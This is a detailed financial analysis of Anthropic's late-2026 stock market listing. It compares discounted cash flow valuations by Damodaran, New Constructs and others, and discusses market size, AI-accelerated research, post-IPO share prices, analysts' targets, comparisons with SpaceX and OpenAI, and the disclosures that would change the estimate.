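Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion two days after the prospectus appeared. He compared reading the prospectus to looking at a gifted kindergartner's report card and deciding how much to save for college. He expected revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036, ranging from $200 billion in his worst case to $1.5 trillion in his best, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post. His other main inputs were an operating margin of 27.5%, $3 of sales for each $1 of capital, and a cost of capital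 of 9.74%.

The reconstruction below uses those inputs and fills in the rest with round numbers. Revenue is $55 billion in 2026, doubles in 2027 and grows more slowly every year after that. The operating margin climbs evenly from zero, Anthropic pays 25% tax on its operating profit, and growth after 2036 is 3% a year.

| Billions of dollars | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 110 | 400 | 725 | 1,000 |
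| Operating margin | 2.75% | 11% | 19.25% | 27.5% |
| Operating profit after tax | 2 | 33 | 105 | 206 |
| Reinvestment | 18 | 37 | 35 | 28 |
| Free cash flow | −16 | −4 | 70 | 178 |
| Free cash flow in today's value | −15 | −3 | 36 | 70 |

All ten years of free cash flow are worth about $205 billion today. The terminal value is $3 trillion in 2036, or $1.19 trillion today. Adding the $132 billion of cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held before the IPO gives $1.52 trillion, within 3% of Damodaran's figure. About 85% of the value of the business comes from the years after 2036.

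Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the value. The two revenue cases scale the yearly increases up or down proportionally.

| Input changed | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| None | $1.52 trillion |
| Revenue reaches $1.5 trillion in 2036 | $2.21 trillion |
| Revenue reaches only $200 billion in 2036 | $0.43 trillion |
| Operating margin reaches 17.5% | $0.93 trillion |
| Each $1 of capital supports $1.50 of sales | $1.27 trillion |
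| Cost of capital is 12% | $1.02 trillion |
| Profit stays level for ten years after 2036, then ends | $0.84 trillion |

The revenue assumption depends on market share. *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (Damodaran, 2026) puts the combined revenue of all AI products at about $250 billion a year, and Anthropic's run-rate is almost a third of that. At that share, the market would have to reach about $3.1 trillion for Anthropic to have $1 trillion of sales. At a 20% share, it would have to reach $5 trillion.

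Pricing power affects both revenue and the margin. In this reconstruction, Anthropic has $1 trillion of sales and $725 billion of costs in 2036. If its prices were 10% lower and customers bought the same amount, operating profit would fall from $275 billion to $175 billion. That is nearly the same as the case with a 17.5% margin, so a 10% price cut would reduce the company's value by more than a third.

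Customer retention has no line of its own in the valuation, so it is easy to forget. A developer that loses customers has to replace them before it can grow, so poor retention lowers revenue. It can also increase the cost of capital, because customers who can leave at any time may cut their spending in a recession, a risk Damodaran raised. Most of all, retention determines how long the profits last. If Anthropic reached every target for 2036 but customers left ten years later, the company would be worth $0.84 trillion instead of $1.52 trillion.

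Anthropic's operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 was minus 3%, or 15% on an adjusted basis, far below the 27.5% Damodaran assumed. But if a company had $1 trillion of sales and spent 15% of that on serving customers and another 20% on everything else except research, it could earn 27.5% and still have about $375 billion a year for developing models. That is about 19 times what Anthropic spends now. The margin is plausible if sales reach that level and rivals don't spend even more.

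The revenue assumption is harder to defend from history. Cape Fear Advisors calculated what a buyer would earn if Anthropic grew like the largest technology companies did in their best decades, starting from sales of about $60 billion. Its results imply growth of about 16% a year for Alphabet and 21% for Amazon. Damodaran's revenue path requires about 29% a year from October's run-rate. But no one would have predicted Anthropic's recent growth from those companies' histories either. Its run-rate grew more than tenfold in each of the three years through early 2026, according to Euronext.

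His worst case is probably worse than it looks in the table. If revenue were on course for $200 billion in 2036, Anthropic would take in about $340 billion from 2027 through 2030. It owes more than $450 billion for computing by the end of 2030, so its margin could not rise as planned unless suppliers released it from some contracts.

### New Constructs' $144 billion

New Constructs, a firm that sells stock research, called Anthropic's offering "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility." It worked backward from a $2 trillion price that investors were discussing at the time, then valued the company under two less favorable sets of assumptions. All three cases have revenue growing 1,000% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. The figures come from *Unprecedented Test Of Investor Gullibility* (Dina and Tiarsmith, 2026), and the revenues for the middle and lowest cases can be calculated from them.

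| | Case that justifies $2 trillion | Middle case | Lowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue growth, 2028 to 2035 | 56% | 36% | 20% |
| After-tax operating margin | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Revenue in 2035 | $3.6 trillion | about $1.2 trillion | about $445 billion |
| Value of Anthropic's shares | $2 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $144 billion |

The case that justifies $2 trillion assumes a margin only half that of the other two cases, so it requires more revenue than it would at a higher margin. It needs an after-tax operating profit of $358 billion in 2035, which Anthropic could earn on sales of $1.8 trillion at a 20% margin. That is still nearly twice Nvidia's current profit.

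New Constructs' middle case gives a value about $400 billion lower than Damodaran's, although it forecasts higher sales than he does, and a year earlier. Risk doesn't explain the gap, since New Constructs' discount rate of 9.33% is lower than his. The margin doesn't explain it either, because 27.5% before tax is about 21% after tax.

Much of the difference comes from $518 billion that New Constructs subtracts for planned spending on cloud services and data centers. Adding it back would raise the middle case to about $1.6 trillion and the lowest to $662 billion. Anthropic owes this money, but subtracting it risks counting the same cost twice, because an operating margin is what remains after the company has paid for its computing. The subtraction would be right only if New Constructs left these payments out of operating costs when it assumed a 20% margin.

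The rest of the gap in the lowest case comes from growth. Anthropic's strong second quarter of 2026 fits all three cases, although Tiarsmith argued that it contradicts the assumption of a slowdown. The slowdown in the model doesn't start until 2028, after a year in which revenue multiplies and another in which it doubles. Growth of 20% a year from a base of $100 billion isn't pessimistic either, since it would nearly match Amazon's best decade. An investor who trusts Amazon's record more than Anthropic's can reasonably value Anthropic at about $660 billion, less than half the IPO price.

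New Constructs' argument is more pessimistic than its numbers. Dina quoted it as writing, "In short, we don’t think Anthropic has a viable business." Yet even its lowest case gives Anthropic $89 billion of after-tax operating profit in 2035, as much as Meta makes now. A company with no pricing power would not earn that much, so the $144 billion isn't an estimate of what happens if the argument is right.

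The evidence for the argument is also selective. In *The Price Is Not Right For Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), New Constructs stresses that Claude Fable 5's input price was about 18 times DeepSeek R1's, and asks why anyone would pay that. But DeepSeek R1 dates from January 2025, and customers have always been able to buy an old model cheaply. The much newer Kimi K3, in the same chart, costs $3 for input and $15 for output, which made Fable 3.3 times as expensive, still a large premium to defend. New Constructs also says that only good data justifies a high price, and promotes its own AI product on that basis.

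### Phalippou's case against forecasting

In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the Oxford finance professor Phalippou (2026) sees little use in forecasting cash flows to 2045 for a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago, in an industry where the leader can change within months. He put his own valuation at "under $1 billion" and said he had no cash flow model to support it.

A value under $1 billion is hard to take literally for a company with $132 billion of cash and short-term investments. Anthropic's shares could become worthless if sales collapsed, because its non-cancelable contracts are larger than its cash. But a valuation also has to allow for the other possible outcomes.

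Phalippou's more serious argument is that a forecast's inputs matter more than its mathematics. He joked that the difference between a $1 trillion valuation and a $1.5 trillion one probably depends on whether the analyst uses long-run growth of 3% or 3.5%. In the reconstruction of Damodaran's valuation, that change adds only $91 billion, or 6%. But moving 2036 revenue between Damodaran's own limits changes the value by almost $1.8 trillion, so Phalippou is right about the inputs, and the problem is bigger than his joke suggests.

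Even forecasts for a few months ahead have failed. In April 2026, the forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026) gave Anthropic only a 10% chance of a first-day market value above $1.04 trillion. In November, Anthropic ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.28 trillion.

But an investor who refuses to forecast still acts on a view when buying or turning down the shares at $1.5 trillion. Phalippou prefers the method of private equity firms, which choose a holding period and a target return and then calculate the highest price they can pay. This reverse valuation still requires a guess about what the company will be worth at the end of that period.

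Phalippou makes such a calculation himself. At 25 times earnings, a price of $1.4 trillion requires $56 billion of yearly profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20% net margin. These figures are less than a third of those for the $1.5 trillion price, mainly because they include no return for the years the buyer waits for the profit. They would justify the $1.4 trillion price if Anthropic earned that profit this year. If the profit takes ten years to arrive and the buyer wants a return of 12% a year, the same price requires revenue of about $870 billion.

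An investor can also use the model without knowing which forecast is right. Damodaran's best and worst revenue cases give values of about $2.3 trillion and $0.52 trillion, each including the $92.5 billion that Anthropic raised in the IPO. If those were the only two outcomes, a buyer at $1.5 trillion would need a 55% chance of the better one to earn the required return on average. Nobody can measure that chance precisely, but a buyer can judge whether it seems closer to 30% or 80%.

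Two of Phalippou's reasons for doubt concern the business. The first is that AI depends on scarce infrastructure, which may let suppliers keep much of the profit. He cited research, reported by Bloomberg, that found local opposition had blocked or delayed 45 American data center projects, worth about $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. Such delays would slow Anthropic's growth and raise its costs, but they would also keep computing power scarce, which would help developers maintain their prices.

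The second is that no developer has a secure lead. On the Arena leaderboard, where people compare anonymous answers from two models, Anthropic scored 1,503 in March 2026, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The scores work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means people would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. That lead seems too small to support a high price for decades. But something beyond the quality of short answers was clearly bringing customers to Anthropic, because its run-rate revenue was $47 billion in May, while xAI, only 8 points behind, had reached just $3.2 billion by June.

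### How large the market could be

In *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026), Trefis made the optimists' case that analysts are wrong to measure AI against the $1 trillion software industry. When a hospital uses Claude to process insurance claims, the alternative is to pay people to do it. The market would then be as large as the wages of everyone whose work AI can do.

Anthropic takes this view too. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company would tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's economic output (cited in Fortune, 2026). According to Cape Fear Advisors, the prospectus valued the work of knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion in 2025, measured by their wages. Revenue of $1 trillion would be less than 2.5% of that.

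Coding alone could hardly produce $930 billion a year in revenue. If the world has 30 million professional programmers and every one of them spent as much as the heaviest Claude Code users on Anthropic's enterprise plan, up to $1,500 a month, Anthropic would take in $540 billion a year even if it had no competitors. Agents might eventually write far more software than programmers could supervise, but a valuation of $1.5 trillion is easier to justify if Claude also succeeds in fields such as law, finance and customer service. Damodaran noted that about 1,900 customers spend more than $1 million a year on Claude, up from fewer than a hundred a year earlier. This is some evidence of wider demand, though much of that money pays for coding.

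A wage bill overstates the revenue an AI developer could earn, because AI can do only part of the work, customers won't pay as much for AI as they paid in wages, and other developers will win some of the sales.

revenue = wages × share of work AI does × price as a share of those wages × developer's market share

If AI does 20% of $40 trillion worth of knowledge work, customers pay a quarter of the wages it replaces, and Anthropic has 30% of the market, its revenue is $600 billion. To reach $1 trillion on the same terms, AI would have to do a third of all knowledge work. If competition pushed the price down to 5% of wages, Anthropic's revenue in the first case would be only $120 billion for the same work, and customers would keep nearly all of the savings.

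The outcome depends heavily on how much of the savings customers keep, and so far they have kept a good share. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that each new release cuts the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. If the cost of a task dropped 40% a year and Anthropic's revenue still grew from $81 billion to $1 trillion in ten years, the number of tasks customers run would have to more than double every year. Use of AI has recently grown faster than that, but growth at that rate would have to last a decade.

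Trefis supports its case with an older McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year in productivity. Revenue of $930 billion would give Anthropic 21% to 36% of that gain, before its rivals, suppliers or customers received anything. The estimate may be too low, because AI has become much more capable since. But investors who use the estimate to defend a high price need the true gain to be several times larger.

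The assumptions also have to leave room for other companies. As the fund manager Roger Montgomery explained, entrepreneurs and investors can overprice rival companies by counting the same market share more than once, which Damodaran calls the "Big Market Delusion." At a 12% return, 25 times profit and a 20% margin, OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation requires revenue of about $780 billion in ten years. Together with Anthropic's $930 billion, that is almost seven times what all AI products earn today, and it includes nothing for Google, SpaceX or anyone else. Both valuations can be right only if the market becomes enormous. In his August slides, Damodaran valued all AI product companies at $5 trillion, probably a conservative figure, and estimated that they would need combined revenue of $5 trillion in ten years.

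### AI that speeds up its maker's research

The most ambitious argument for a high valuation is that AI will improve AI. If Claude can do much of the work of Anthropic's researchers, the company can build better models sooner, and those models can speed up the research again. Mowshowitz described this as the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus, under the name "closing the loop." The research firm SemiAnalysis made a simpler version of the argument, in which Anthropic uses its coding profits to pay for new models that extend its lead.

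Faster research would improve almost every input in a discounted cash flow. Better models would bring in more customers and support higher prices. Research might also cost less. Anthropic spent 60% of its revenue on R&D in the first half of 2026, so if it halved that cost and kept the savings, its operating margin would rise by 30 percentage points. A lead that kept growing would also make profits after 2036 much safer.

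Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival and AI doubles the speed of Anthropic's research. In one year Anthropic does two years' worth of work while the rival does one, so its lead grows to 18 months of work at the rival's pace. But if the rival's research also becomes twice as fast, the rival needs only three months to do the work that separates them. Anthropic then has half as long to earn back the cost of each model. Armstrong expects something like this second case, because models that help build their successors should make existing models obsolete even sooner.

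Whether rivals can keep up is therefore crucial, and OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own to help with research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will lose to its competitors if it does not close the loop. Faster research is then partly necessary just to stay in business, so a shareholder shouldn't count all of it as extra profit. Savings on research may not last either, since a developer that can run twice as many experiments for the same money will probably run them if its rivals do.

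Some investors may think one company will pull so far ahead that no rival can catch up. If Anthropic had a 5% chance of becoming worth $20 trillion in today's money, that chance alone would be worth $1 trillion, and none of the cases from Damodaran or New Constructs includes anything like it. But this estimate depends entirely on the probability and the eventual value, and nobody can check either. Changing the probability from 5% to 1% would lower the estimate by $800 billion.

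Governments would also be likely to regulate or tax such a company. In his August slides, Damodaran points out that the largest markets for AI are also the ones in which the most people lose well-paid jobs. He expects pressure for rules that protect those jobs, for employers to keep paying people they lay off, and perhaps for special taxes on income from AI. Anthropic's shareholders could therefore count on keeping a smaller share of the resulting profit as its models replaced more human work.

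## Comparing the estimates with what the market paid

Only private investors had put a price on Anthropic until its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Over the next eleven trading days, the shares sold for as little as $73.85 and closed as high as about $126.

### The listing at a constant share count

In August, six of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times that they expected a listing at $2 trillion or more, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*. They expected annualized revenue of $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of the year. Other AI shares were selling for about 55 times revenue, which made $2 trillion look modest. But an investor who justifies a valuation by comparing it with other shares has to lower that valuation when those shares fall.

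By November 10 the guidance had dropped to $70 to $78 a share, valuing the company at up to $1.4 trillion. Dina reported that Jeff Zell of the research firm IPO Boutique told Reuters a low range lets investors bid the price up. The shares sold above the range, at $83. Anthropic also increased the sale from 825 million shares to the 980 million reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic to Debut on Wall Street with $1.5 Trillion Valuation* (2026), and the banks then bought another 147 million. Anthropic (2026) put its proceeds at $117.6 billion before fees, including the private sale to suppliers. That is $25 billion more than the last amendment to the prospectus implied, and it raises the company's available money from about $239 billion to $264 billion.

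The table uses the same fully diluted count of 18 billion shares for every price. The opening price comes from Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026), and the first close from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Sina Finance's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) gives the low and the December 3 close. On December 4 the shares gained a little over 4%, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen vor dem Wochenende* (2026), which puts the latest close at about $126.

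| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per share | Value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Backers' expectation | about $111 | $2 trillion |
| November 10 | Planned range | $70 to $78 | $1.26 to $1.40 trillion |
| November 18 | Offering price | $83 | $1.49 trillion |
| November 19 | First trade | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| November 19 | Close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion |
| November 24 | Close | $81.91 | $1.47 trillion |
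| November 25 | Lowest trade | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion |
| December 3 | Close | $121.04 | $2.18 trillion |
| December 4 | Close | about $126 | $2.27 trillion |

News reports still use different share counts. On December 3, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) valued the company at almost $2.2 trillion with the shares at $122.14, while Yicai's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) gave $1.57 trillion at $119.90. The second figure makes Anthropic appear to have fallen well short of the $2 trillion its backers hoped for, but its shares were 8% above the price that valuation implied.

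### Returns by entry price

Anthropic's valuation rose 55% between the May round and the offering, but the May investors earned less than that because part of the increase was money from new shareholders. The May investors' return depends on the price per share. Expressing every price in today's shares removes the effect of any split.

Anthropic created about 1.42 billion shares in November, so about 16.58 billion of today's 18 billion existed before the sale. Dividing the $965 billion May valuation by that number gives a price of $58.20 a share. The May investors bought 6.7% of the company for $65 billion, so about 15.46 billion shares existed before they invested. Dividing the $380 billion February valuation by that number gives $24.60 a share.

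The last column of the table assumes that Anthropic is worth $3 trillion in ten years and that its share count grows by 2% a year.

| Bought at | Price | Return by November 24 | Return by December 4 | Yearly return if worth $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February round | $24.60 | +233% | +412% | 18.7% |
| May round | $58.20 | +41% | +116% | 8.9% |
| Offering | $83.00 | −1% | +52% | 5.1% |
| First trade | $111.50 | −27% | +13% | 2.1% |
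| December 4 close | $126.00 | | | 0.8% |

The two private prices are estimates and probably a little low, because Anthropic will also have granted shares to employees since those rounds. If the private valuations excluded the roughly 2 billion shares that convertible notes and similar securities could create, the February price was about $28 and the May price about $66. Even on that assumption, the shares have never traded below the May price.

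In the last column, Anthropic doubles in value, but most of its recent buyers still do badly. The offering buyer would earn about as much as a US government bond pays, and the December buyer would earn almost nothing. If Anthropic were worth $6 trillion instead, the offering buyer would earn 12.7% a year and the December buyer 8%.

Damodaran's $1.48 trillion estimate comes to about $89 a share after adding the money raised and the shares issued in the offering. His worst and best revenue cases, as reconstructed earlier, come to about $30 and $129 a share, and New Constructs' $144 billion estimate comes to $8. Every market price so far has fallen between Damodaran's two cases, but the December 4 price of $126 was close to his best case. The method that gave a required yearly revenue of $930 billion at the offering price gives about $1.4 trillion at $126.

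### Anthropic's own news and the fall in AI shares

Between October 6 and November 20, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Much of the slide from $2 trillion to $1.4 trillion therefore probably had little to do with Anthropic.

Part of the fall in AI shares was specific to Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 17 over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation for alleged export violations. Deutscher (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* that Nvidia's shares jumped 30% on the day he returned.

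Anthropic's shares lost about 16% between their first close and November 24. A little over half of that came on November 20, when Anthropic fell 8.5% and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD fell about 14% and about 13%. Some of that day's news was specific to Anthropic, though. Apple was reportedly planning its own AI agent, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. The rest of the fall is harder to attribute to the market, because Anthropic slipped on November 23 while other AI shares rallied, and dropped another 6% the next day.

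The market accounted for even less of the recovery. Anthropic gained 29% and the Nasdaq 3.8% over the two sessions of November 27 and 30, according to the daily figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If Anthropic's shares normally move twice as far as the Nasdaq, the market accounts for about 8 of the 29 percentage points.

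In those days, Anthropic posted research on cryptography that its model had produced, and Amodei proposed federal rules for AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) warned that the timing of Amodei's proposal did not prove that it moved the shares. The index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes as of the close on November 30, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares around then at whatever price. Such buying can raise a share price even if no one's opinion of the company has changed.

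### Interest rates

Higher interest rates reduce Anthropic's value more than that of most companies because so much of it comes from profits after 2036. In the reconstruction of Damodaran's valuation, adding a quarter of a percentage point to the cost of capital lowers the value by about 5%.

But interest rates can't explain the swings in Anthropic's shares since the listing. Futures prices implied a 94% chance of a December rate increase on the day Anthropic listed, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026), and about 95% on December 4, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Between those dates, Anthropic's shares fell by a third from their opening price and then rose by 70%.

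### Why eleven days settle little

The forecasts behind Anthropic's value cover ten years or more. Investors could not have learned enough about 2036 in just over a week to explain a 70% rise.

Only 1.127 billion shares, about 6% of the fully diluted total, were on public sale. Sina Finance counted about 2.3 billion shares traded by December 3, so the average public share had changed hands about twice in ten sessions. Short-term traders were setting the price, and a few eager buyers or sellers can change it substantially. More shares will reach the market as early investors and employees are allowed to sell.

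Early trading has also been a poor guide to how other companies later performed. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) notes that Facebook's shares fell below their offering price on their second day of trading in 2012. Facebook, now Meta, has since become one of the most profitable companies in the world.

Private investors sometimes agree on a price that nobody else would pay. The listing at least showed that Anthropic's May investors had not done so, because outside buyers put in more than $90 billion at a price about 40% higher.

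### Analysts' targets and doubts

Three brokers, Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush, began covering Anthropic with positive ratings in the week after the listing. Their highest price target, $150 a share, would value the company at $2.7 trillion. It was 83% above the November 24 close but only 19% above the latest close. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives & Co. predicted that the shares would reach $120 by the end of the year, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated news digest. The shares passed that price three days later.

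None of these four firms is among the 22 that Anthropic listed as managing the sale. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led it, and JPMorgan, whose analysts had doubted Anthropic's prices in 2025, also took part. Banks that manage an offering usually wait about 25 days before publishing research on the company, so many of their reports should appear in mid-December. Those banks earned fees from the sale and may want to work on Anthropic's next one, which gives them a reason to write favorably about the company. The other brokers have a similar but weaker motive, because they may want to work on OpenAI's upcoming listing.

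The skeptics mostly objected to the price, not the company. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) quotes Rolfes of PitchBook as saying, when the shares were at $91, that "the growth plan is largely priced in". He added that large offerings have historically earned modest returns in their first year. Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management told Reuters that the shares had probably been overpriced at the offering. The shares have since risen by half, but this doesn't refute either man because both were talking about periods longer than two weeks.

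### SpaceX as a comparison

SpaceX went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, and its shares fell below the offering price about a month later. It is one of the few listed American companies that train frontier models, but its valuation also includes its rocket and satellite internet businesses.

The value an investor assigns to SpaceX's AI division depends on how much they subtract for the rest of the company. If rockets and satellites were worth $1 trillion (an invented figure), the AI business would account for $770 billion, or about 240 times xAI's June run-rate revenue of $3.2 billion. If they were worth $1.5 trillion, it would account for $270 billion, or 84 times. Anthropic's multiple at its offering was 19. Either SpaceX's investors expected xAI to grow enormously, or they were paying mostly for rockets and satellites, and the share price alone can't show which.

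Bad news about Anthropic's finances would also hurt SpaceX, because the two companies have a spending agreement. AiSeek reported that it covers up to $120.5 billion through 2029, well above the $15 billion a year that PitchBook gave in June.

### OpenAI's price and listing plans

OpenAI remains private. Its funding round at a $1.25 trillion valuation was still open in early December, and The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) described a listing next year as possible. A long delay in listing could hold back the conditional part of Amazon's investment.

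OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, Xinhua reported. Media reports cited a muted response to GPT-6.2, but OpenAI didn't release that model until November, so the response can't explain why revenue was flat in October.

At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI costs 25 times its annualized revenue. Anthropic costs 28 times its October run-rate at the latest share price, and its revenue was still growing quickly that month. If public investors valued OpenAI at 19 times revenue, Anthropic's multiple at its offering, OpenAI would be worth $950 billion, and anyone who bought at $1.25 trillion would lose about a quarter of their investment. At Anthropic's latest multiple, OpenAI would be worth $1.4 trillion.

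Anthropic's shares rose on the day investors reacted to OpenAI's shortfall, while Nvidia fell 7.8% and Oracle, which has a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, reached a three-year low. Investors may have concluded that OpenAI was losing business to Anthropic. Chip makers had less to gain from that shift, because other companies might not place the orders that OpenAI can't afford.

### Who would bear a loss

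Anthropic's May investors have large gains on paper, but investors who buy before a public offering usually have to wait months to sell, and by then they have normally lost their liquidation preference. OpenAI's newest investors probably still have theirs, but they have no public market in which to sell. Other people can share the risk by buying shares in SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder. Those shares fell 14.5% on November 20.

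Anthropic's options and stock units cover about 2.84 billion shares, worth roughly $358 billion at $126 each before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. Employees hold most of these awards and also depend on Anthropic for their salaries. An employee who received $300,000 of stock units at $126 would hold units worth about $195,000 if the price returned to its November 24 level. Anthropic might then have to grant more shares to keep its staff, which would pass part of the loss to other shareholders.

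In *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, Almazora (2026) reports that most clients who manage their own accounts at the fund company Vanguard stayed out of the offering. Many of them will own Anthropic anyway through index funds. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that these funds could buy up to 30% of the shares offered, which would have cost more than $30 billion at the November 30 close. That price was 28% higher than what the offering's buyers had paid less than two weeks earlier. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) forecasts that Anthropic will also join the Nasdaq-100, which would bring more such purchases. Nasdaq will name the new members on December 11.

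The seven suppliers that bought $26 billion of shares at $83 had gained about $13.5 billion by December 4. But Anthropic owes $451.6 billion for computing by the end of 2030, much of it to Google, Microsoft and other large suppliers. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, these suppliers could lose money on their shares and, at the same time, lose far more in canceled orders and unpaid bills.

### Disclosures that would change the estimate

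Anthropic will now report its results every quarter. The table shows what would raise or lower an estimate most. Each effect per share comes from changing a single input in the reconstruction of Damodaran's valuation, so the effects overlap and can't be added together.

| Disclosure | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate | Possible effect per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue by type of work | Fast growth outside coding | Coding still provides nearly all the growth | +$38 to −$61 |
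| Gross revenue retention | Customers from 2025 keep nearly all their spending | Many leave or cut back | up to −$38 |
| Operating margin, counting shares given as pay | Research takes a shrinking share of sales | Research grows as fast as sales | −$33 for ten points |
| Spending on capacity and how much of it sits idle | New data centers fill quickly | Anthropic pays for machines it doesn't need | up to −$14 |

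Revenue has the widest range because it depends on the size of the market as well as Anthropic's share of it. The year-end run-rate will be an early sign of where revenue is heading. Anthropic needs to add about $19 billion to October's $81 billion to reach the bottom of the range its backers expected in August. That is almost twice October's increase, with two months to achieve it.

Gross revenue retention would be the most informative single number, since no outsider knows it. If customers who joined in 2025 kept spending through the months when Anthropic's models disappointed them, an investor could assume the company's profits will last longer. Investors paying $126 a share already assume a good deal of customer loyalty, so a poor figure would probably move the price more than a good one.

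OpenAI's prospectus will be the main disclosure for the company. It should contain more recent accounts than those for 2025 and the cancellation terms of contracts worth about $730 billion. If OpenAI can leave most of those contracts cheaply, it can absorb two months of flat revenue. Otherwise, each further month without growth increases the amount it must raise from new investors.
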